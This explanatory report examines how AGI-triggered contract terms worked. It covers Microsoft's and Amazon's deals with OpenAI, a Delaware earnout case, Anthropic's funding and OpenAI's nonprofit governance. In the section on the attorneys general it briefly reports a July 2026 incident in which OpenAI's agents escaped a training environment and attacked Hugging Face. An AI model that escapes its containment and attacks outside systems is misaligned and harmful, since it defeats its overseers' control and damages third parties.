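Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, illustrates the conflict with numbers. The entrepreneur has 10% of the cash flow and values continuing the project at $100. If closing it would save $200, together they would be better off closing it, but the entrepreneur would continue because a 10% share of the saving is only $20. If closing it would save $80, they would be better off continuing, but the investor would close it to gain $72. Whoever has permanent control will therefore sometimes make the wrong choice. Aghion and Bolton's solution is to make control depend on something that a court can check and that tends to reflect the true state of the project, such as the year's profits.

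After using a system for a month, both companies might know whether it is AGI and still be unable to prove it to a judge. It is easy to prove that a panel has verified a declaration, because the panel can put it in a letter, so the 2025 terms made the trigger much easier to enforce. But in *Financial contracts and contingent control rights*, which extends the model, Vauhkonen (2003) points out that a signal like the panel's verification is useful only if it correlates closely enough with the truth.

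Even with an accurate panel, the chance that a verified declaration was true would have depended partly on how selective OpenAI was in declaring AGI. Suppose the panel judges correctly nine times in ten. If OpenAI makes a declaration only when there is an even chance that it has achieved AGI, 90% of the declarations that the panel verifies will be true. If OpenAI makes one when the chance is one in ten, only half of the verified declarations will be true.

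Vauhkonen's version also comes close to describing the panel. When the signal is neither good nor bad, the two sides share control, and if they disagree, one of them is chosen at random to get its way. He notes that a neutral third party with the deciding vote would have the same effect, because neither side can predict that vote when it signs the contract.

Real contracts often work this way. Hart cites a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies, mostly in software and information technology. Investors typically took full control if the company did badly and gave up most of their control if it did very well, and some rights depended on events such as a patent or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The AGI clause also shifted control towards a developer that succeeded. But the venture capitalists kept their rights to the company's cash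 flow, whereas Microsoft would have lost its revenue share just as OpenAI's revenue was likely to be growing fastest.

Aghion and Bolton first based their model on a difference of opinion between entrepreneur and investor, but switched to private benefits on the advice of other theorists, as Bolton (2014) recalls in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*. The abandoned version fits OpenAI and Microsoft better. In it, the entrepreneur is more optimistic than the investor, insists on control where they disagree most, and is willing to give it up elsewhere. OpenAI did roughly this in 2019, when it licensed its pre-AGI technology and kept AGI for itself. Bolton admits that the theory has given finance chiefs little practical guidance, and it would not have helped much with choosing an expert panel.

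### The Auris milestones

A recent Delaware case gives a better idea of how a court would handle a disputed trigger. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion more if the business met ten milestones. For the largest regulatory milestone, J&J would owe $400 million if the FDA cleared a robot called iPlatform by the end of 2021 through its 510(k) process, which is for devices similar to one already on the market. J&J promised to work towards the regulatory milestones as hard as it would for its own "priority" devices. It paid none of the $2.35 billion.

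Within days of the purchase, J&J tested iPlatform against its own robot, Verb, in a contest that took more than 80 Auris staff away from their planned work. iPlatform won, but J&J merged the two projects anyway, although it expected a year's delay. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot was valued lower than the two separate ones, the finance chief replied that it looked better "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment".

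The FDA then required new robots like iPlatform to use a different process, De Novo, which is for devices with no close equivalent. J&J treated the milestones as unachievable and recorded a gain of about $984 million because it no longer expected to pay for them.

In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024), the trial judge found that J&J had broken its promise and awarded more than $1 billion. The judge also relied on the duty of good faith that Delaware law implies in every contract, and held that it required J&J to pursue De Novo approval once the 510(k) route had closed, even though the contract mentioned only 510(k).

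The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. Writing for a unanimous court in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, LeGrow (2026) explained that judges may use the duty of good faith to fill a gap in a contract only when something happens that the parties could not have anticipated. The FDA had announced in November 2018, before the parties signed, that it might change the process, so Auris could have asked for a clause to cover this but didn't.

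LeGrow upheld most of the rest, because iPlatform could still have met the later milestones through 510(k) once it had its first approval. Will had valued each missed milestone by multiplying the payment by the chance, as of signing, that the milestone would be met. That came to $300 million for the first (75% of $400 million) and $600 million for five later ones (80% of $750 million), so the appeal removed a third of the contract damages. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Auris's former shareholders, put the final judgment at about $811 million, which would also include interest and fraud damages.

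If Delaware law governed the Microsoft agreement, this ruling would have made the agreement's exact wording very important. If the later agreements kept the singular "system" of the 2019 definition and OpenAI reached the same result with a collection of specialised models, it would be in much the same position as Auris, having achieved something equivalent by a route the contract did not name. A deadlocked panel would raise a similar problem, because a court would be unlikely to invent a way around a deadlock that lawyers could easily have foreseen. *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to write alternative routes into the milestone.

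*LeGrow* would also have helped Microsoft because it restates an older rule from *Blish v. Thompson Automatic Arms*, in which an underwriter could cancel a sale in its "absolute judgment" but had to use that power honestly. OpenAI's board would have had trouble defending a declaration based on a coding agent if internal messages showed that the directors did not believe it was AGI.

J&J, however, saved money by missing its milestones, while OpenAI would have saved money by reaching AGI. A promise of effort like the one that won the case for Auris's shareholders would therefore have helped Microsoft little, since it had more to fear from a premature declaration.

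Auris's former shareholders sued in October 2020 and got their final judgment in January 2026. The case took that long even though nobody had to argue about whether the FDA had cleared the robot, which anyone could look up. A lawsuit over AGI would also have had to settle whether the milestone had been reached.

### From "unchanged" to gone in two months

The panel was still in place on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement with Microsoft that day, OpenAI (2026) said that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", without explaining either. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and the revenue share would include income from OpenAI's deals with other cloud providers. Azure would remain the only host for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests.

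That arrangement soon came under strain from a deal to make Amazon's cloud business the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. According to Foley, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue. The Information's *OpenAI-Microsoft's Averted Legal Battle, Google’s Pentagon Deal, Musk v Altman Opening Statements* (2026) described negotiations between Altman and Nadella to avoid a legal battle over it. The AGI clause seems to have been dropped as part of the same bargain, so a dispute about which cloud could sell OpenAI's products probably did more to end the clause than any progress towards AGI.

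The new terms came out on 27 April. As OpenAI (2026) described them:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, though they launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support them.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".
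- Microsoft no longer pays a share of its own revenue to OpenAI.

Willison and Foley both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended. For the revenue share, that reading is hard to dispute. Exclusivity, which had also depended on AGI, ended outright. OpenAI did not mention research IP, so the October rule might still apply to research methods and internal models, in which case the panel would still have a role. That seems unlikely in an amendment meant to simplify the partnership, but the published terms do not rule it out.

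### Who gave up what

Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and its position as the only host of OpenAI's API, and it accepted a limit on its revenue share. In return, it stopped paying OpenAI, and a declaration of AGI could no longer cut off its income. OpenAI gave up Microsoft's payments and the chance to end its own payments early by declaring AGI. It gained the right to sell everywhere and a fixed end date for its payments.

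Exclusivity, which looks like the largest of these concessions, had already lost some of its value. Foley points out that OpenAI had deals with Amazon and Google, so the amendment was mostly Microsoft officially approving what was happening anyway. Foley's colleague David Berry thought that both companies gained from being less tied to each other. He said Microsoft can now offer customers the best models from any developer, while OpenAI "has to be the best of the best" to attract cloud providers. Another colleague, Wes Miller, read the amendment as an admission that neither company was clearly in the lead any more, and expected it to ease regulators' worries about Microsoft locking in its customers.

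Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, also saw benefits for both companies. He said in a note, quoted in the Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step* (2026), that the deal put OpenAI on "a strong path forward" to selling shares to the public and helped Microsoft depend less on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had its own reason to want OpenAI well funded, because OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion, and could pay for its orders more easily if it could raise money from the public.

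Whether Microsoft got a good price for the AGI clause depends on the size of the cap, which OpenAI did not disclose. On the illustrative revenue figures used earlier, uncapped payments from 2026 to 2030 would total $99 billion, and a verified declaration at the end of 2027 would have cost Microsoft $80 billion of that. A $90 billion cap would cost it $9 billion for certain, which is worth paying solely to remove the risk of a declaration if Microsoft puts the chance of one above about 11%. A $50 billion cap would cost $49 billion, and the chance would have to be above 61%. If the cap is that low, Microsoft must have placed a high value on the rest of the deal, such as keeping the money it used to pay OpenAI.

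### The same declaration under three contracts

The table below assumes that OpenAI declares AGI and that the declaration is verified on 1 January 2027. The 2023 terms did not provide for a panel, so the 2023 column assumes that the board declares AGI under the charter's definition and that the courts uphold the decision. Much of that column relies on court documents and press reports because the companies did not publish the terms. The date is a year earlier than in the previous example, which raises the revenue share at stake from $80 billion to $92 billion.

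| | 2023 terms | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares, the panel verifies | Nobody, for the rights in the published terms |
| Models OpenAI builds afterwards | Microsoft loses access | Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, with safety guardrails | Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Ends for new models | Ends for the licence and API hosting | Already ended in April 2026 |
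| Research methods and internal models | Microsoft probably loses access to new ones | Microsoft loses its rights four years early | Unclear, but probably no effect |
| Revenue share paid to Microsoft | Probably ends | Ends | Continues through 2030, up to the cap |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Reported bar stays until 2030 | Compute thresholds no longer apply | No effect announced |

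## Amazon's conditional investment and the cloud contracts

On 27 February 2026, two months before Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due on 31 March and the rest later. Reaching a milestone under the AGI clause would have ended contractual rights, but under the Amazon contract it would release the remaining $35 billion. Press reports linked this later payment to AGI, but Amazon blacked out the condition in the copy of the contract it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

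### The terms of the $35 billion commitment

The contract is a letter, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), in which an Amazon subsidiary promises to buy 50,895,254 preferred shares in OpenAI for $34,999,999,447.98. That is about $687.69 a share, the same price as for the first $15 billion. There were three ways a purchase could come about:

| Event | What Amazon buys | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon chooses to buy | Any or all of the shares | Sixth business day after Amazon's notice |
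| A "Mandatory Funding Event" | All remaining shares | Five business days after Amazon receives OpenAI's notice |
| OpenAI plans to list its shares | All remaining shares | Four weeks after OpenAI's notice, or five business days after it publicly files to list, whichever is later |

Amazon could therefore buy early and in parts if it liked the price, but either of the other two events would oblige it to buy everything that was left. If Amazon had not invested the full amount by 31 December 2028, the commitment would lapse.

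The letter's definition of the Mandatory Funding Event is redacted, and the readable parts don't provide for an expert panel or other outside judge. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, which is not long enough to evaluate whether a new model is AGI. Either the condition was easy to check, or someone would have settled the matter before OpenAI sent the notice.

Delaware law governs the letter, and a dispute would have gone to the Delaware Court of Chancery, where the Auris case began. That case showed that who gets the money can depend on a milestone's exact wording. The lesson therefore applies directly to this contract, although only the two companies know the wording.

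Either company could ask the court to order the other to complete the sale. Damages were a weaker remedy because, except in cases of intentional fraud or wilful misconduct, neither company could recover more than the part of the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid, and OpenAI could not claim lost profits. If a late payment had caused OpenAI to lose a data centre or its lead over a rival, OpenAI would have had to bear most of that loss itself.

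Even after a genuine milestone, Amazon could refuse to invest if OpenAI had agreed to sell itself, was in insolvency proceedings or lacked regulatory approvals. Other grounds for refusal, which are redacted, concerned the companies' commercial agreements and a "Specified Event". OpenAI had to report any such event within two business days of its senior managers learning of it, and the event could later end. A lawsuit by Microsoft would fit that description, but so would many other events.

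The whole commitment would also end if either company validly terminated a joint collaboration agreement they signed the same day, under which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would offer services built on OpenAI's models. GeekWire points out that this agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know what would allow either company to terminate it.

### When OpenAI would gain from forcing a purchase

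Amazon could buy at the February price whenever it liked, so the Mandatory Funding Event mattered most when Amazon would rather not buy. If OpenAI's shares had risen by 50%, Amazon's $35 billion would buy shares worth $52.5 billion, and the milestone would only speed up a purchase Amazon already wanted to make. If the shares had fallen by 40%, the same money would buy shares worth $21 billion, and a forced purchase would move $14 billion from Amazon to OpenAI and its other shareholders.

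If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI would have gained most from declaring it when its business was doing badly, which is also when a declaration is least likely to be true. OpenAI might also have been short of cash then, and for that reason alone would have valued receiving $35 billion within a week.

A true declaration would have suited Amazon much better than it would have suited Microsoft under the AGI clause. Microsoft stood to lose access and income just as OpenAI succeeded, while Amazon would have acquired more OpenAI shares at a price set before that success. Amazon would therefore have had little reason to contest the declaration.

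### Whether the hidden milestone was AGI

Two days before the companies signed, The Information reported that the $35 billion could hinge on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. It cited three people involved who had communicated with OpenAI executives, and said the terms were still under negotiation. The signed contract matches the rest of the report, with $15 billion first, $35 billion later, and a public listing as one of the triggers. That makes the reported AGI condition more believable, although the companies could have changed it in the two days before signing.

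On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman told CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a signal that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause. Taken at face value, the remark rules out a term like Microsoft's, under which exclusivity or payments would end at AGI. But it would still be true if the Mandatory Funding Event were AGI, because reaching that milestone would oblige Amazon to invest, not end the deal.

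Reports published after the signing also suggest a technical condition. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described the $35 billion as contingent on a listing or a "technological milestone". In August the Financial Times described the condition as a major AI breakthrough, according to 张's Chinese-language summary in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. A purely financial target, such as a level of revenue, is therefore unlikely.

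They do not show that the contract used the charter's definition of AGI, and there are some reasons to doubt that it did. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), its summary of the deal for the SEC, refers to "specified milestones" in the plural, so the event may have combined several tests. Amazon also said in its press release that it expected to invest the $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Expecting AGI in the charter's sense within months would have been bold, though Amazon may have had a listing or the other conditions in mind. The most likely milestone is a test of what OpenAI's models can do, which the negotiators may have called AGI but probably defined more narrowly.

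### Why the June filing did not force Amazon to pay

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration statement a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. A confidential submission lets the SEC review the document before investors see it. The submission was only the first step towards an obligation for Amazon to pay.

OpenAI also had to notify Amazon of the expected listing date at least six weeks ahead, and payment would not be due until five business days after OpenAI publicly filed an S-1. In June, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by CBS News that it had "not decided on timing yet" and that it might be a while, because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. By August it expected to start the listing process in 2027, according to 环球网's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026), which also drew on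 the Financial Times.

Amazon's summary for the SEC describes the trigger slightly differently, as OpenAI completing a listing. The letter takes precedence over the summary, and under the letter's timetable Amazon would normally have paid OpenAI before trading began. If a condition had delayed the purchase until after the listing, Amazon would instead have bought ordinary shares at an effective price equal to the February price, even if the market price had fallen below it.

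### Amazon paid anyway

Amazon had invested the full $35 billion in OpenAI by 31 July 2026. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which cites Amazon's quarterly filing of 31 July. The first figure is consistent with the cash flow statement in Amazon's (2026) results for the quarter, which shows $24.4 billion spent under a line that includes acquisitions and stakes in private companies. That $13.7 billion and the $10 billion Amazon invested in Anthropic in the same quarter, reported in Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026), account for nearly all of the $24.4 billion.

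Amazon did not explain why it paid, and OpenAI had not gone public. A Mandatory Funding Event would normally have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, whereas a voluntary purchase could cover any portion of them. The $13.7 billion payment therefore appears to have been voluntary, unless regulators had approved only part of the purchase. The use of instalments does not by itself rule out that a milestone forced Amazon to pay the last $21.3 billion in July.

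The Financial Times report makes that unlikely. According to 张's summary, OpenAI had met neither condition, and Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April, which formally allowed AWS and other cloud providers to supply services to OpenAI. The timing of the $35 billion investment thus seems to have depended on OpenAI settling its dispute with Microsoft over the Amazon deal, not on any advance in AI.

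By paying so early, Amazon gave up the option to wait until the end of 2028 and buy at the February price only if the shares had risen or a trigger forced it to. It had no paper profit to lock in, because the $852 billion valuation still current in August was the $730 billion from before the funding round plus the $122 billion raised in it. Amazon presumably thought that a stronger partner and customer was worth more than the chance to wait. At the $852 billion valuation, its $50 billion bought nearly 6% of OpenAI, although the Financial Times put the stake at about 5%.

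The letter's purchase obligations ended automatically once Amazon had paid in full. By the time people began arguing over AGI again in September 2026, declaring AGI could no longer have released any money under the letter.

### SoftBank, Nvidia and AMD

SoftBank and Nvidia, the chip designer, each agreed to invest $30 billion in the same funding round. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed that each planned to pay in three instalments, and did not link the payments to AGI. According to IFR (2026), a financial news service, Nvidia's investment came with a commitment from OpenAI to buy more of Nvidia's chips. The known condition on Nvidia's investment therefore concerns OpenAI's purchases, which the two companies can count.

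AMD, Nvidia's competitor, made a similar deal in October 2025, except that the customer gets the shares. It gave OpenAI a warrant to buy AMD shares, which becomes usable in stages. In the warrant, AMD describes it as an incentive for OpenAI to make "substantial purchases" of AMD products. A model that attracted enough customers to fill more data centres would help OpenAI meet a condition like that, but a declaration of AGI would not.

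### Computing that OpenAI must still pay for

OpenAI's cloud contracts with Amazon are larger than Amazon's investment. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement to use hundreds of thousands of Nvidia processors through AWS, as RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS* reported. The February 2026 deal added $100 billion over eight years and committed OpenAI to using about 2 gigawatts of capacity (roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors) on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon expects that use to begin building up in 2027.

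Spread evenly, the two AWS commitments come to about $18 billion a year. That is more than OpenAI's revenue in 2025, and close to the annual rate of just over $20 billion it had reached by the end of that year. The payments will probably start lower and rise as the chips arrive. OpenAI has also committed $250 billion to Microsoft's Azure. At $18 billion a year, Amazon's $50 billion investment would cover less than three years of OpenAI's payments to AWS, so much of the money may return to Amazon as cloud revenue.

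The published terms do not reduce any of these bills if OpenAI reaches AGI. If OpenAI declared AGI based on a system that customers found no more useful than the last one, it would owe the same amount and have no additional revenue to pay it.

A system that could do most people's jobs would increase OpenAI's need for computing, because every working copy has to run on chips. If a copy doing one person's job needed one kilowatt, a figure invented for illustration, two gigawatts would run two million copies at once, little more than 1% of the number of people employed in the United States. Customers would want far more work than OpenAI's chips could do, and AWS could ask a higher price for any capacity beyond what it had already promised.

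Amazon (2026) disclosed in its first-quarter report that the expanded agreement also requires AWS chips to meet performance obligations, but it did not give the targets or the penalties. If the chips fall short, OpenAI may be able to pay less or take its business elsewhere. Chip performance is easier to test than AGI because engineers from both companies can run the same program on a chip and time it.

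Amazon also depends on OpenAI being able to pay. At the end of March, customers had committed to buy about $364 billion of future services, mostly from AWS, under contracts longer than a year. Amazon does not publish OpenAI's share, but $138 billion would be more than a third of the total.

### Anthropic's milestones

Amazon's agreements with Anthropic also release money in stages, but the release depends on Amazon itself delivering computing capacity. After investing $8 billion between 2023 and 2025, Amazon bought another $5 billion of shares in the spring of 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. None of that $20 billion was available at first. As Amazon delivers capacity, Anthropic can choose to draw the amounts released, giving Amazon convertible notes or, after a listing, ordinary shares in exchange.

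The arrangement gives Anthropic money at about the time it has to pay for new computing capacity. Anthropic plans to secure up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, more than twice OpenAI's commitment. Delays to Amazon's data centres would also delay the money, however good Anthropic's models are, and declaring AGI would not change the amount available.

By the end of July, Amazon had paid $18 billion of a possible $33 billion, according to 张. Amazon appears from these figures to have also used an option to buy $5 billion of shares in a later funding round, which would have reduced the $20 billion facility to $15 billion.

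The terms Amazon has disclosed for Anthropic contain no trigger based on AGI or on what a model can do. They do not show what is in Anthropic's separate agreements with Google and with Microsoft, which GeekWire reports has invested $5 billion. Amazon's stake has become very valuable without such a trigger. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, nearly twice its operating income. Most of that $53.4 billion came from its investments in Anthropic.

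## Who controls a developer after AGI is reached

Amazon's investments entitle it to a share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's profits, but do not let it choose what either company does with its most capable model. That depends on each developer's internal rules about who appoints the directors, who can stop a release and who receives the profits. OpenAI wrote its first rules of this kind when it had no products to sell and AGI seemed remote. It is unclear whether anyone could make a developer follow such rules once AGI had made compliance expensive.

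### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI promises in its charter, under "Long-term safety", to stop competing with a project that is close to AGI and to help it instead. It made this promise because it was worried about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions".

The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success as the trigger for OpenAI to stop competing with another developer, but more than one developer can have such a chance at once. Suppose OpenAI's researchers give a competitor a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and their own company 60%. The competitor passes the suggested threshold but is not clearly ahead, so OpenAI could go on competing without obviously breaking its commitment for as long as it believed it was in the lead.

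The competitor must also share OpenAI's values, and OpenAI would presumably decide whether it does. Elon Musk, who founded the competing developer xAI, testified in April 2026 that he expected AI to be "smarter than any human" as soon as the following year (*Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Even if xAI were about to build such a system, OpenAI could say that xAI does not share its values. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI leaders founded, comes closer to meeting the requirement. But Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames a deep schism between OpenAI and Anthropic for the race to build more powerful models.

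The charter also leaves unclear what OpenAI would have to do. OpenAI could stop trying to build AGI and keep selling ChatGPT, or it could close the whole business. It could assist the competitor with a few safety researchers or with all of its data centres. American courts usually refuse to enforce a promise whose essential terms the parties have not yet agreed on. The competitor could hardly sue in any case, since it has no contract with OpenAI.

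An agreement of this kind might be illegal. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including one in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinating on the pace of AI development would need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI made the charter's promise alone, which is legally safer, but to keep it OpenAI would have to sign a contract with a competitor and then leave the market.

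OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise but now gives it much less prominence. On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out the company's five guiding principles in *Our principles*, which mentions neither the promise nor the charter. He expected only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI's public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) named the same five principles as the company's guide, but the charter was still on its website that month.

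Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that by November, Altman and Greg Brockman were asking AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. That proposal would restrain all developers together, whereas under the charter OpenAI would yield to one of them.

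Though neglected, the charter has some legal force because the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote it into their conditions for OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation. California's conditions require the for-profit company to publish the charter, while Delaware's go further and require the company to use the charter's principles in carrying out its mission. Both also forbid directors to consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues. The promise to step aside is in the charter's safety section, so directors who wanted to keep it could argue that they had to ignore the cost to investors. The conditions would therefore protect a board that chose to step aside, but would probably not be enough to compel an unwilling board to do so.

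### Profits above the cap

The profit cap, which reserved any excess for the nonprofit, was a firmer commitment because OpenAI put it in its contracts with investors. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. OpenAI also regarded the cap as a safety measure, explaining in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that limiting shareholders' returns would give it less reason to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

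OpenAI dropped the cap on returns in 2025, before it could affect anyone. Altman had argued in a letter that the cap made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not when there were many. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), added that the nonprofit would now have major resources "before AGI arrives". This is an advantage because a charity that wants to prepare the world for AGI needs the money beforehand.

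Critics thought the nonprofit had sold too cheaply. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits but received about a quarter of the shares. He also noted that OpenAI had not said how much "significant additional equity" the Foundation's warrant would bring.

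The warrant is the only part of the new arrangement tied to enormous success, and it may take effect late. It requires the share price to rise tenfold, or about 16.6% a year over 15 years. OpenAI says the rise is measured "after 15 years", which, read literally, means waiting until late 2040. If AGI raised the price twentyfold by 2030 and a crash then undid most of the gain, the Foundation might get nothing from the warrant.

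Removing the cap did not require breaking a contract, because the nonprofit was entitled to the returns above the cap and its own board agreed to the exchange. The attorneys general served as the outside check on whether the exchange was fair, and Delaware's office hired the investment bank Moelis to help it judge.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group, through a special class of shares called Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, gives the holder of those shares the sole power to appoint the company's directors, so Microsoft could not appoint a director by buying more ordinary shares. The Foundation can also remove directors, although the memorandum does not describe that power as exclusive. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell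 the company, change the mission or weaken the Class N rights.

None of these powers depends on AGI. A declaration would neither return the company to the nonprofit nor release it from the nonprofit's control.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds the most important power over a new model, which is to halt its release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This also limits Microsoft. Altman testified in May 2026 that Microsoft may commercialise OpenAI's technology only to the extent that OpenAI does, and that it would not get a system OpenAI held back for safety reasons, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

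Halting a release does little to control a system that OpenAI does not plan to release, such as an AGI used only for its own research. The committee also oversees model development and can require "mitigation measures", which might cover internal use, but the memorandum does not mention such use. The Foundation can also ask for access to OpenAI Group's models and research to support its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

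How independently the Foundation uses these powers depends on its directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review one year after the agreement, says the Foundation's board has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Their two votes are not enough to remove a chief executive. The review adds that Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract.

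Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the for-profit. The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 is evidence that it once tried. But he returned within days and most of the directors who had fired him left, so a future board might well hesitate to try again. Kolter said at trial that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

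### The attorneys general's conditions

According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, OpenAI's original plan in December 2024 was for an ordinary public benefit corporation and a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general therefore won substantial concessions. Delaware's attorney general began her review in October 2024 and listed the commitments she had obtained in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit would keep control, the safety committee would stay with the nonprofit, and the committee's chair would not sit on the company's board.

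The Delaware and California attorneys general can also enforce these commitments. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Under California's memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both offices have reserved the right to go to court.

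The conditions' main weakness is that many require notice rather than permission. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but might have only three weeks to understand the deal and, if necessary, ask a judge to stop it. If a buyer made an offer for OpenAI just after the company built AGI, those three weeks might be the only time for public review.

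Gioino reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured (*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, 2026). But the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so a judge would probably start with the certificate. Delaware's office still describes the mission as including AGI's "safe development and distribution".

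Attorneys general also have to decide that a case is worth bringing. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's office is investigating a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That investigation concerns harm that has already occurred. It would be harder to prove that directors had put profit before the mission in a decision about AGI, because the same people would be responsible for both and could usually give a safety reason for their decision.

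### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce the nonprofit's purpose himself. He testified that he had not opposed a for-profit arm, but that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog". As he described it, profits would be limited, and the for-profit would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out".

By Musk's account, a declaration of AGI would have had more drastic effects than anything in the Microsoft contract. It would have ended the investors' claims on future profits and returned everything to the charity. But his account does not specify who would decide that AGI had been reached, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that no documents supported it. Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller, testified that he had not heard of any conditions on the donations. Altman testified that Musk had once wanted 90% of a for-profit OpenAI for himself.

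The case depended heavily on whether Musk was entitled to bring it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims he made on the nonprofit's behalf because he lacked standing, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). California's attorney general could have let him sue in the state's name, as a "relator", but refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk was left to argue that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a stated purpose. In March 2025 the judge said that if the donations had created a trust, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI (2025) replied that there was no such trust for Musk to enforce.

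The court did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose or was free to do so. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only questions about the statute of limitations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

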